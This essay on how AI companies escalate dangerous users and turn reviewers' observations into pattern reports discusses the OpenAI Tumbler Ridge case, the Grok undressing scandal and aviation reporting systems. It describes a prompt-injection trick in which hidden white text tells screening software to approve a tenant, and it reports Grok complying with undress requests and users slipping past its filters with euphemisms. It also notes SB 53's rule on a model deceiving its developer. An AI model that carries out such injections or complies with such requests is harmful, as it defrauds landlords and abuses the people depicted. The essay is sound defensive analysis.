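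Case escalation means passing one dangerous user or conversation to someone with authority to act. Companies rarely reveal how they decide such cases, but after the Tumbler Ridge case, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting, journalists investigated, and dozens of people sued.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what it denies

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that an automated system had detected the account. Reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. From what the reviewers could see at the time, OpenAI found no "credible and imminent planning", so it only banned the account. Van Rootselaar later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered after her name became public.

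The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the conversations, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some saw the conversations as a sign of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. OpenAI has also said that it considered alerting the police (Fortune, 2026).

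The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026, and seven lawsuits by victims' families followed in California. On 2 September, another 30 people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, also sued in California. The complaints allege that the software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended giving the chats to the police, and that the company's leaders vetoed this (Claims Journal, 2026). According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs blame the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a political strategist. OpenAI denies the claims.

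How to prevent a repeat depends on which account is correct. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied the existing criterion, which was too strict. If the plaintiffs are right, the safety team judged the case correctly and people with other responsibilities overruled it. A better criterion would not be enough in that case, because the same people could overrule the next recommendation.

The two sides also disagree about the ban, which did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT for long. According to Futurism, the families argue in their lawsuits that OpenAI doesn't really ban violent users, and that she followed the company's own instructions for opening a new account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for finding users who return after a ban, but admitted that it had missed her.

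Outsiders can't easily check whether the conversations from June 2025 should have worried OpenAI more. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones magazine, has reviewed large parts of it and found long violent fantasies about mass killings and talk of becoming notorious (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). But Follman was describing both accounts, and the reviewers in June 2025 had seen only the first, so some of the most alarming messages may not have been written yet.

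### The criteria and the number of referrals

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that in 2025 it required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" before it would contact the police. It has since loosened the criteria. O'Leary explained that a user may be dangerous even if they don't mention the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat, so reviewers no longer need all three. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

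The letter dates the change only to "several months" before February 2026. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that Global News asked the company for the exact date and got no answer. The date would help show whether OpenAI had already found its old criteria too strict by the time of the attack, and whether it then reviewed the accounts it had banned while using them. Reviewing those accounts in the autumn of 2025 could have led OpenAI back to Van Rootselaar.

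The new criteria still refer to an "imminent and credible" risk. The attack happened about eight months after the ban, so in June 2025 it was not imminent in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI would refer the same account now, its reviewers must be reading "imminent" more loosely or accepting weaker evidence. Knowing that the user later committed murder also makes it easy to say that one would have reported the account. A fairer test would be to give reviewers old cases, some of which ended in violence, without telling them which.

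A strict requirement that a threat be imminent also leaves little time to respond. Follman reports that Van Rootselaar's last exchanges with ChatGPT, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of past school shootings. A reviewer who read them that day would have had much better evidence than the reviewers in June, but perhaps only hours to find out where she was and persuade the police to act.

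OpenAI now makes many more referrals than it used to. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Employees had argued in a meeting for more referrals, while the legal team defended users' privacy. In October OpenAI announced more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

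The two figures can't be compared directly. The older is a newspaper's account of a typical year, and the newer is OpenAI's count for three months. OpenAI doesn't say what it counts as a referral, so a report sent to two police forces might count once or twice. Rijo notes that the company also doesn't say which countries received the reports, or how many concerned threats to specific people. The number of users, the classifiers and the criteria may also have changed between the two periods.

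Even so, 200 a quarter would be more than 800 a year, at least 26 times the old figure. Differences in counting are unlikely to explain all of that, so OpenAI very probably reports more people than it used to. But it's impossible to tell from the count whether the company now finds more dangerous users or reports more harmless ones. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027, with new editions every six months, but has not committed to publishing how many referrals turned out to be justified.

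### How likely an attack has to be

A reviewer can't be certain that someone will attack, so the company must decide how likely an attack has to be before it reports the user. This depends on how bad the two mistakes are. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, a report about someone who would not have hurt anybody, and M the harm from a miss, an attack that a report would have prevented.

Let p be the chance that the user will attack, F the harm from reporting a user who wouldn't have attacked, and M the harm from failing to report one who will. The expected harm is (1 − p)F if the company reports the user and pM if it doesn't. Reporting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the case when p is greater than F/(F + M).

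If missing an attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for reporting is a 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, chance of an attack. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. A company that waited until an attack seemed more likely than not would in effect be treating a wrongful report as just as bad as a murder.

The formula seems to favour reporting almost anyone who worries a reviewer, partly because it assumes that a report always prevents the attack. If the police would stop only one attacker in four, a report prevents a quarter of the harm on average, and the threshold in the first example rises from 1% to almost 4%.

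Nobody knows what the police would have done. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as Owen (2026) reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The RCMP, Canada's national police force, would have had to find grounds to act on violent stories typed into a chatbot, and its actions would have had to still make a difference eight months later. But its officers could have visited the home and asked about weapons, which OpenAI could not do. A report with even a modest chance of preventing eight deaths would have been worth making, unless it would have required OpenAI to make thousands of similar reports about harmless people.

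A company can also reduce F by responding more mildly. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also plans to end chats automatically when someone keeps fixating on violence, and may pause the accounts of people who do so repeatedly. If a milder response prevents as many attacks as a police report but does a tenth as much harm when the alarm is false, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%. But pausing an account probably prevents far fewer attacks than a police visit, since the user can still buy a gun.

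No reviewer can read a chat and tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, so reviewers rely on criteria instead, such as whether the user has named a target. To find out what probability a criterion corresponds to, a company would have to learn what became of the people it reported, and of similar people it didn't report.

### Why most reports would be wrong

Attackers are so rare that even good reviewers would mostly report people who are not going to attack anyone. Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 accounts that software has flagged for violence, and ten belong to attackers. The reviewers refer eight of the ten to the police. They also refer 1% of the other 99,990, which is about 1,000 people. Only 8 of the roughly 1,008 people referred, or 0.8%, are attackers.

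Most of the referrals are wrong even though these reviewers recognise 80% of the attackers and correctly clear 99% of everyone else. Harmless users outnumber attackers 9,999 to one, so a 1% error rate among them produces far more mistaken referrals than there are attackers to find.

Whether 0.8% is acceptable depends on F and M. The reviewers cause 125 false alarms for every attacker they find, so the policy is better than reporting nobody if a miss is more than 125 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would say it is. But the company could also choose a stricter criterion. The table compares the two criteria, again with invented numbers.

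| Criterion | Attackers referred | Attackers missed | Others referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 4 | 100 | 5.7% |
| Loose | 8 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

If the loose criterion covers everyone the strict one does, it adds two attackers and 900 harmless people. That is 450 false alarms for each additional attacker, compared with an average of 125 per attacker for the loose criterion as a whole. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the loose criterion is better than never reporting anyone, but the strict criterion is better still, so a company that looked only at the average would loosen its criterion too far.

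A second review can greatly improve these numbers. Suppose investigators re-examine the 1,008 cases before anyone calls the police, dismiss all but 50 of the false alarms and keep seven of the eight attackers. About one in eight referrals to the police would then involve a real attacker. OpenAI does something similar when it sends serious cases for further investigation. However, an investigator who reads the same chat as the first reviewer will often make the same mistake. A second review helps most when it adds new information, and the police have information that OpenAI lacks, such as earlier complaints about the person.

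Canada's government seems to have considered a step in between. According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, the government's talks with Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly concerned a procedure in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. Experts outside the company would have less reason to protect its image, but they would have to read many private conversations by people who had done nothing wrong.

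The example treats everyone who is not an attacker as harmless, which makes the referrals look worse than they would be. Some of the 1,000 might be violent partners or stalkers, and a police visit could protect someone even if the user was never going to attack a school. But false alarms can also lead police to miss real threats, because officers can suffer from alert fatigue just as reviewers can.

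### The case against a low threshold

A false alarm can do much more harm than an awkward conversation with the police. Rijo describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT for two months to talk about murdering his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody. In August 2026 he went home with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

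His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved a child's life if he meant what he wrote, but if he didn't, he lost nearly two months of freedom because of it. The lawyer's complaint matters either way, because someone who reads only half of a conversation can't tell whether the user was, for example, continuing a story that the chatbot had helped to invent.

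If 100 of the 1,000 people wrongly referred in the example each spent 54 days in custody, they would spend almost 15 years there in total. They would also find it hard to complain to the company, since they may never learn which message led to the report or who read it.

When OpenAI explained in 2025 that it might report users, critics also raised practical objections. Futurism asked how the company could work out where a user was, and what would stop someone from impersonating another person and typing threats to get armed police sent to that person's home. This form of harassment, known as swatting, already happens by telephone. A low threshold for reporting makes it easier, because a less convincing threat is enough to trigger a report.

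People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could report them. OpenAI accepted this argument for users who might hurt themselves. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reported that in 2025 the company said it did not refer these users to the police because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts has similar reasons to want privacy, and might be less dangerous after talking about them. The argument is weaker for threats to others, because the potential victims have not agreed to take the risk. But a lower threshold for reporting could leave reviewers with fewer attackers to find if dangerous users move to a model that nobody monitors.

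### The case for reporting more

The families and governments point out that OpenAI had information nobody else had. Its staff had read the conversations, and some were worried, but the police and the school could not weigh evidence they had never seen. On this view, the company can report a user without being confident that an attack will follow, because a report can be a request for someone with more information and more power to take a look, rather than a verdict on the user.

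This seems to have worked in some cases. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he was then arrested. According to the entry, which the OECD's incident monitor generated with AI, the report plausibly prevented harm. The case is a good argument for reporting some users but a weaker one for a low threshold, because a user who describes in detail how he will kill a particular woman might well have met the strict criterion too.

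After meeting OpenAI in February 2026, Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canadians expect AI companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national minimum threshold because he did not trust companies to set their own when they face no apparent consequences for getting it wrong. The Tyee (2026) similarly objected that, under OpenAI's new commitments, the company would still decide alone and would only act more aggressively on its decisions.

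This objection is stronger than the complaint that OpenAI's threshold was too high, because F and M are different for a company than for everyone else. When a company stays silent about a dangerous user, other people get hurt, and the company suffers only if the public learns what it knew. When it reports too many people, it may lose customers. A company that considers only its own interests would therefore report too few. After Tumbler Ridge, companies may instead be pushed to report too many. Missing an attacker can now lead to dozens of lawsuits, while nobody publishes a count of wrongful reports, so a cautious lawyer might advise reporting anyone who sounds alarming. OpenAI's rise to more than 200 referrals a quarter is consistent with both better detection and this kind of self-protection.

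A common standard, such as a legal duty to report, could correct the incentives to over-report and to under-report if it also required companies to publish their mistakes. The base-rate problem would remain, so legislators would still have to choose between the strict and loose rows of the same table. They would be doing so shortly after a massacre, when a missed attacker is much easier to imagine than 900 false alarms.

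### Why this was not a warning of new misuse

In June 2025 the review queue successfully detected the threat. Software flagged one dangerous account among those of several hundred million users, and some of the people who discussed it recognised the danger about eight months before the attack. OpenAI's decision after that discussion did not prevent the harm. More reviewers or a better classifier would not have changed the decision, but a better system for finding banned users might have given OpenAI another chance to act when the user returned.

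The case is therefore poor evidence about whether reviewers notice novel misuse. OpenAI already had a rule against violence and software to detect violent content. The employees who wanted to call the police recognised that a familiar kind of conversation might be serious. As in the chikungunya case, they noticed something that a count of flags would not have shown, but it concerned one person rather than a change in how people were using ChatGPT.

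The same queue could also have produced a pattern report, in which a reviewer points out that something new keeps happening. For example, a reviewer might have noticed that several people banned for violence were back within a week, and that the software for finding them had missed them all. The reviewer could have reported this even if none of those users was dangerous enough to report to the police. If the reviewer was right, OpenAI could have fixed the software for all banned users at once.

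The threshold for such a report should also be far lower. A mistaken report about a pattern takes up about an hour of a colleague's time and doesn't send police to anyone's home. If missing a real pattern would do as much harm as losing 200 hours of work, the threshold F/(F + M) is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the reviewer should write the note even if there is only a 1% chance that it matters. If a company trains its reviewers to escalate only credible and imminent threats, they may not report these patterns.

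## How a reviewer's report of a new pattern can reach someone who can act

Suppose software flags a chat as fraud, and a reviewer opens it. The user asked the chatbot for a reference from a landlord who doesn't exist, with a line in invisible white text telling the letting agent's screening software to rate the tenant as reliable. Fake references are a familiar fraud, but the reviewer hasn't seen one written partly for another AI system before, though they vaguely remember something similar from last week.

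The reviewer only has to make a decision on this chat. They choose "fraud", the user gets a warning, and the next chat opens. The day's fraud count rises by one, as it would for any fake reference. The user isn't dangerous enough for case escalation, and nobody is assigned to find out whether the hidden line matters. A colleague who opens a similar chat tomorrow won't know about this one.

A pattern report would preserve the reviewer's observation regardless of what they decided about each item. It can be very short, with a description of what recurs, links to the examples, and a note on what the reviewer is unsure about. The reviewer doesn't have to prove a trend, because an analyst with search tools can check for one in an hour, which a reviewer could not do in a month.

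### What xAI's workers saw before the Grok scandal

In September 2025, Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* reported that some people training xAI's chatbot Grok had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Of the 30 current and former workers the news site interviewed, 12 had come across sexually explicit material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’*. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* (2025), users had asked for sexual images of children or sexual stories about them, and staff said Grok had sometimes complied. These workers saw what users were asking for, although they labelled Grok's replies to improve the model, much like OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily, and did not enforce a usage policy.

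Three months later, Grok posted sexualised images of real people across the social network X. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that it posted 1.8 million such images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that it posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The two problems only partly overlapped. The workers' most alarming reports concerned children, while most of the images in the scandal showed adult women whose photos strangers had edited and published. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, includes an account that matches the scandal more closely. A person who worked with Grok's image generator told them that, from spring 2025 onwards, users frequently asked it to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok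 complied about 90% of the time.

That date fits the history of Grok's features given in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The table combines the two accounts.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to April 2025 | Grok's public account on X began to make images on request, then to edit them |
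| Spring 2025 | The worker began to see "undress" requests |
| June 2025 | A post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views |
| July 2025 | A new image model preserved people's faces better |
| 23–24 December 2025 | X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including other users' |
| 28 December 2025 | The companies became aware of the problem, by their own account |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocked such requests to the public account |
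| 14 January 2026 | xAI extended the block to its other versions of Grok |

At least one worker therefore seems to have seen the requests about six months before the companies say they knew. The worker described this after the scandal, when its importance was easy to see, and it is unclear from the article whether they reported it at the time. Some of the misuse in December was also new. Users had begun to get around the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss", which nobody could have reported in the spring if nobody was using them yet.

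Other warnings circulated inside the companies. xAI told workers to flag illegal content in an internal system, and later to tell their managers as well. But according to Storyboard18, the system was meant to keep this material out of Grok's training data. That protects the next model but does little about the users making the requests or the feature that responds to them. No published account traces a worker's flag to the people who designed the image tools. Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, notes that xAI made no reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for 2024, but that figure doesn't show what happened to flags from 2025.

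Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Hindsight can't explain all of this evidence, because some of it predates the scandal. Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, cites a November 2025 report by The Information that X's staff feared the image tool "could lead to the spread of illegal or otherwise harmful images".

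The companies' risk assessments rated the risk much lower. xAI's privacy assessment rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X's three annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A pattern report with 20 examples of Grok undressing people on request would have been direct evidence against these ratings.

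The metrics also gave little reason to doubt them. Musk had been promoting a measure of how many seconds users spent with Grok, and during the scandal, average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. Hash-matching could not recognise a newly edited image. By 6 March, X had removed only 126 posts containing this kind of material in response to reports from Canadian users, and xAI told the commissioner it could not reliably produce such a figure for Grok's own app and website.

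A better channel might not have prevented the scandal. One of Gold's sources said that staff had taken their concerns about Grok's content to Musk himself, and another said that Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on the image tool shortly before the scandal. Virginia's attorney general argues in a lawsuit that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, replied that such images have no place in Grok and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. If the attorney general is right, the company had enough information and made a bad choice. In that case, a better channel would help only if someone below the chief executive could act on a report, or if someone outside the company could later find out that the report existed.

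### What pilots and doctors report

In 1974, an airline crew approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place, and their airliner hit the mountaintop, killing everyone on board.

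The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976, was the response. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report things that went wrong or nearly did. Specialists analyse each report and remove anything that could identify the sender. If they find a hazard that needs attention, they alert an organisation that can fix it. NASA says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which keeps pilots from non-essential tasks during critical stages of a flight. NASA is judging its own work, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

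A separate programme for charter and business flights offers better evidence that such reports provide new information. Members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026) submitted 760 voluntary reports in the first half of 2026, and 703 of them (92.5%) were "sole-source", which generally means that the authorities learned of the event only because someone reported it. Most of the others concerned events such as declared emergencies, which air traffic control would have known about anyway. An AI company could similarly calculate what share of its accurate pattern reports concerned something that no metric had picked up.

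In medicine, a few good descriptions can be enough to raise suspicion of a new danger. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride and the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz independently linked severe limb defects in babies to thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women also took for nausea. Both began with small numbers of cases, which were enough because the defects were otherwise so rare. If a defect normally occurs in one birth in 100,000, a doctor who attends 500 births a year would expect to see one every 200 years, so three within a few months are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

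A drug that causes headaches is much harder to catch this way, since every doctor sees patients with headaches. The same should be true of chats. Even if a reviewer described them carefully, three investment scams in ordinary business English probably wouldn't stand out the way three references with hidden instructions to screening software would.

### Building a channel for reviewers

The form should let a reviewer record "something new" as well as a verdict, so that a chat can count as fraud and still lead to a pattern report. It should also accept reports of things that break no rule. NASA takes reports of hazardous situations as well as unsafe events, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. xAI's system, by contrast, was for child abuse material and other illegal content. A worker who saw Grok put an adult stranger in a bikini may have had no obvious place to report it.

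All these notes should go into one log, whichever firm employs the reviewer. In the earlier model, a shared log collected three sightings of a scam months before any single reviewer was likely to have three. The airline whose plane nearly hit the mountain had, in effect, its own log, but TWA's pilots couldn't read it. Duplicate reports are also useful. The 760 charter reports described only 432 events, and a second account of the same event may include a detail that the first one missed.

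Someone must be responsible for reading the reviewer's report. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety staff at X had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact, and that three senior people responsible for Grok's safety or behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. A company should therefore give the job to a role that is always filled, with a deputy, and print that role's address on the report form. Otherwise reviewers have to rely on personal contacts, as Meta's trusted partners did.

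A deadline for an answer would keep reports from sitting unread, but a badly designed one can close them automatically. Human Rights Myanmar suspected that Facebook's software was rejecting reports when a time limit ran out. An overdue pattern report should go to a more senior person, and only a person should be able to close it. One working day seems reasonable for a first answer, even if the analyst only asks for more examples.

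The recipient needs to be able to check whether the reviewer is right by searching other conversations under the company's privacy rules. Sometimes they should also be able to restrict a feature before they are certain. X and xAI started searching for violating content on 28 December but took 11 days to block the requests on Grok's public account. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate implies that Grok produced an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day. Even if the true number was a tenth of that, an early block on editing photos of real people would have spared many of those people.

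Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Gold that restrictions of this kind can slow replies, use more computing power and reject harmless requests. A sensible compromise would be a narrow restriction that expires after, say, 72 hours unless a senior manager renews it. The manager would then have to review the evidence and decide whether to keep the restriction, and the company would have a record of the decision.

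NASA can't order anyone to repair a runway light, only alert those who can. This is partly deliberate. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, asked NASA to run the system because it recognised that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from using it. Presumably the regulator's power over people discourages them, not its power over runways. So the person who receives pattern reports could have authority over a feature, but should have none over reviewers' pay, ratings or contracts.

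Reviewers should also hear what happened to their reports. NASA publishes excerpts from the reports it receives in a monthly newsletter that gets over 1.5 million reads a year, so people in aviation can see that somebody uses what they send. NASA gives no figures on whether this leads to more reports. An AI company could tell each reviewer individually whether the pattern they reported was new, already known, or harmless. Those answers would also teach reviewers what is worth reporting.

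### Contractors and fear of punishment

Contractors need access to the same form, because they do much of the reading. Besides pilots' reports, NASA's system received 1,302 reports from flight attendants, 260 from mechanics and 233 from dispatchers in February 2026. These workers can notice hazards that a pilot can't. Where companies already collect safety reports, NASA arranges for them to forward the data electronically, so that nobody has to report twice. Firms that supply moderators to AI companies could forward their moderators' reports in the same way.

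A contractor's reviewers should be able to write to the AI company directly, as well as to their supervisor. The supervisor may have promised the client a daily number of decisions, and may see pattern reports as lost time or as criticism of the client. xAI's instruction to tell a manager works only if the manager passes the message on. Staff turnover is another problem. According to Tangermann, xAI laid off 500 people in September 2025, including workers who labelled data. Some of them may have known about patterns that nobody had written down, and a short exit questionnaire would have been an easy way to ask.

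People who fear for their jobs will report less. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a safety presentation. He says he had told his supervisors in various reports that Grok discriminated against some racial groups, and that he also worried it could help people make bombs or biological weapons. The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026) reports that neither xAI nor its parent company immediately responded. These are one side's claims, and they don't concern undressed photos. But colleagues who heard such a story might well keep quiet, whether or not a court later believed it.

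NASA's system keeps the identities of people who file reports confidential, and the FAA can't use their reports to discipline them, with some exceptions (GAJSC, *NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System Celebrates 50 Years*, 2026). The protection deliberately excludes accidents and crimes.

A reviewer who reports a new pattern usually has less to admit than a pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude, but the report may still reveal that the reviewer missed the pattern in ten similar chats last month. The company should therefore promise not to use the report to lower the reviewer's accuracy score. Confidentiality is harder than at NASA, because the report's links to conversations show who reviewed them. The company could let only the analyst see the reviewer's identity and remove it before anyone else reads the report. In a team of five who read Burmese, though, colleagues would guess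 who wrote the report anyway, so a ban on retaliation would matter more than removing the name.

### Whether the channel would fill with noise

Inviting hundreds of reviewers to report anything odd could produce many trivial notes, and NASA's figures suggest that most would lead to no specific action. In 50 years, NASA's system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250.

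Yet the aviation reporting system has worked with ratios like these for decades, because people who know aviation read the reports and pass on only what matters. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 reviewers who each send one pattern report a week. At ten minutes a report, reading them all would take about 167 hours a week, or four or five analysts. If one report in 250 deserved action, the company would learn of four such problems a week. That seems a good use of the analysts' time, though the comparison with aviation somewhat overstates how useful reviewers' reports would be. Pilots have years of training and describe their own flights, while reviewers describe strangers' conversations that they may have read in two minutes.

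Some of the other 249 reports are useful too. NASA keeps many of them in a searchable database, without names, and researchers use them to study problems such as fatigue or confusion over runways. A report that means little when it arrives may become significant months later, when a second one describes the same problem.

Analysts would need to sort the reports by possible harm as well as by number. An analyst should look right away at even a single report that a chatbot has given someone workable instructions for a poison, while a report of strangely similar advertising texts can wait until a second reviewer sends one.

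Too few reports may be a bigger danger than too many, and harder to notice. Air Charter Safety Foundation members sent 1,072 reports in the first half of 2025 and 760 in the same period of 2026, a drop of 29%. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) had already discussed a decline from 210 reports in January 2025 to 146 in June. It suggested that the season, safer flying and better training might explain the decline, but also that people might be reporting less. Doctors, too, fail to report many of the drug reactions they suspect.

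A fall in pattern reports could mean that misuse is declining or that reviewers are reporting less of what they see, so a company shouldn't present it as proof of a decline. To test whether reviewers report new patterns, the company could occasionally place an invented new scam in several reviewers' queues and count how many report it. If a contractor's whole team misses the scam while everyone else reports it, the team may be under too much time pressure or may not know that the reporting channel exists.

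### One report, hour by hour

Suppose the reviewer who found the hidden line works for a contractor, and the AI company has such a channel. The times and numbers are invented.

At 9:40 on Tuesday the reviewer marks the chat as fraud, ticks "something new" and writes: "Fake landlord reference with white text telling screening software to approve the tenant. I think I saw another last week." This takes three minutes, which the contractor doesn't count against the daily quota. The note goes straight to the AI company's log. Software compares it with earlier notes and finds one that a reviewer at another firm wrote six days earlier about "weird invisible text in a rental letter".

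The analyst on duty reads both notes at 10:30. Job applicants have been hiding instructions in their CVs for years, but neither the analyst nor a colleague on the fraud team has heard of the trick being used in tenancy references. At 11:00 the analyst searches the past 30 days of stored conversations for letters with hidden text addressed to software. The search finds 64 conversations from 41 accounts. Classifiers had flagged only nine of them, too few to stand out in the fraud count in a month when they flagged 12,000 conversations as possible fraud.

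Before lunch the analyst reads 20 of the 64. Fourteen are fake references. The other six come from people who build screening software and are testing whether hidden instructions work on it. A ban on all hidden text would therefore hurt people trying to solve the problem. At 14:00 the analyst and a fraud investigator agree on a narrower measure. For 72 hours, the chatbot will refuse to put hidden instructions in a reference for a named tenant.

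At 15:30 the analyst tells both reviewers what the search found and asks for any variants. Wednesday morning's briefing includes a short description and one example, so all reviewers have something specific to look for. By Wednesday evening three more notes have arrived. Two describe the same trick, and the third describes a payslip with the instruction hidden in the file's properties, where the analyst's search would have missed it.

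The restriction is due to expire at 14:00 on Friday. That morning the classifier team tests a replacement classifier on the known fakes and 500 ordinary references, and it wrongly blocks two of the ordinary ones. The fraud team's manager accepts that error rate, lets the restriction lapse and puts the new classifier into use. If Tuesday's search had found only software developers, the analyst would have thanked the reviewer and closed the report after about two hours' work.

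## From a reviewer's observation to an incident report

By Friday afternoon, the company in the example had a classifier that blocked hidden instructions in fake tenancy references, but nobody outside the company had heard about these instructions. Other AI companies whose models might write the same instructions would probably want to know, and so would letting agents who use screening software. Under current laws, whether the company has to tell anyone depends mostly on whether somebody has already suffered serious harm.

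### Hazards, near misses and incidents

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of someone's rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. In a near miss, something begins to go wrong, but luck or someone's intervention prevents the harm.

A chatbot that will hide an instruction in white text in a rental reference for anyone who asks is a hazard. It's a near miss if an applicant sends the reference and the letting agent notices the hidden text, and an incident if the screening software approves the applicant, who moves in and never pays rent.

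A reviewer usually can't tell which of these they are seeing. They see the request and the reply, but the harm usually happens after the user has closed the chat. In the example, 14 of the 20 conversations the analyst read involved fake references, but the analyst could not see whether any landlord had believed one. So as far as the company knows, most of what reviewers notice is a hazard or a near miss. The main exceptions are cases where users report back that a trick worked, or where the harm happens in the conversation itself, as when ChatGPT encouraged people's delusions.

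The labels are also hard to apply consistently. The OECD's news monitor uses AI to classify reports about AI. Its entry *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* covers the people who got accurate answers about biological weapons and poisons from ChatGPT. The monitor labelled this an incident, on the grounds that the answers were a "direct or indirect cause of harm". But the entry doesn't identify anyone who was hurt, so "hazard" seems the better label. The choice matters little in a news monitor, but under a reporting law it can determine whether a company has to tell the government.

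### When a company has to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury.
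- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of the four rules require harm. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. Only the rule about deception could cover a near miss, but it concerns how a model behaves towards its developer, so it has little to do with misuse by users.

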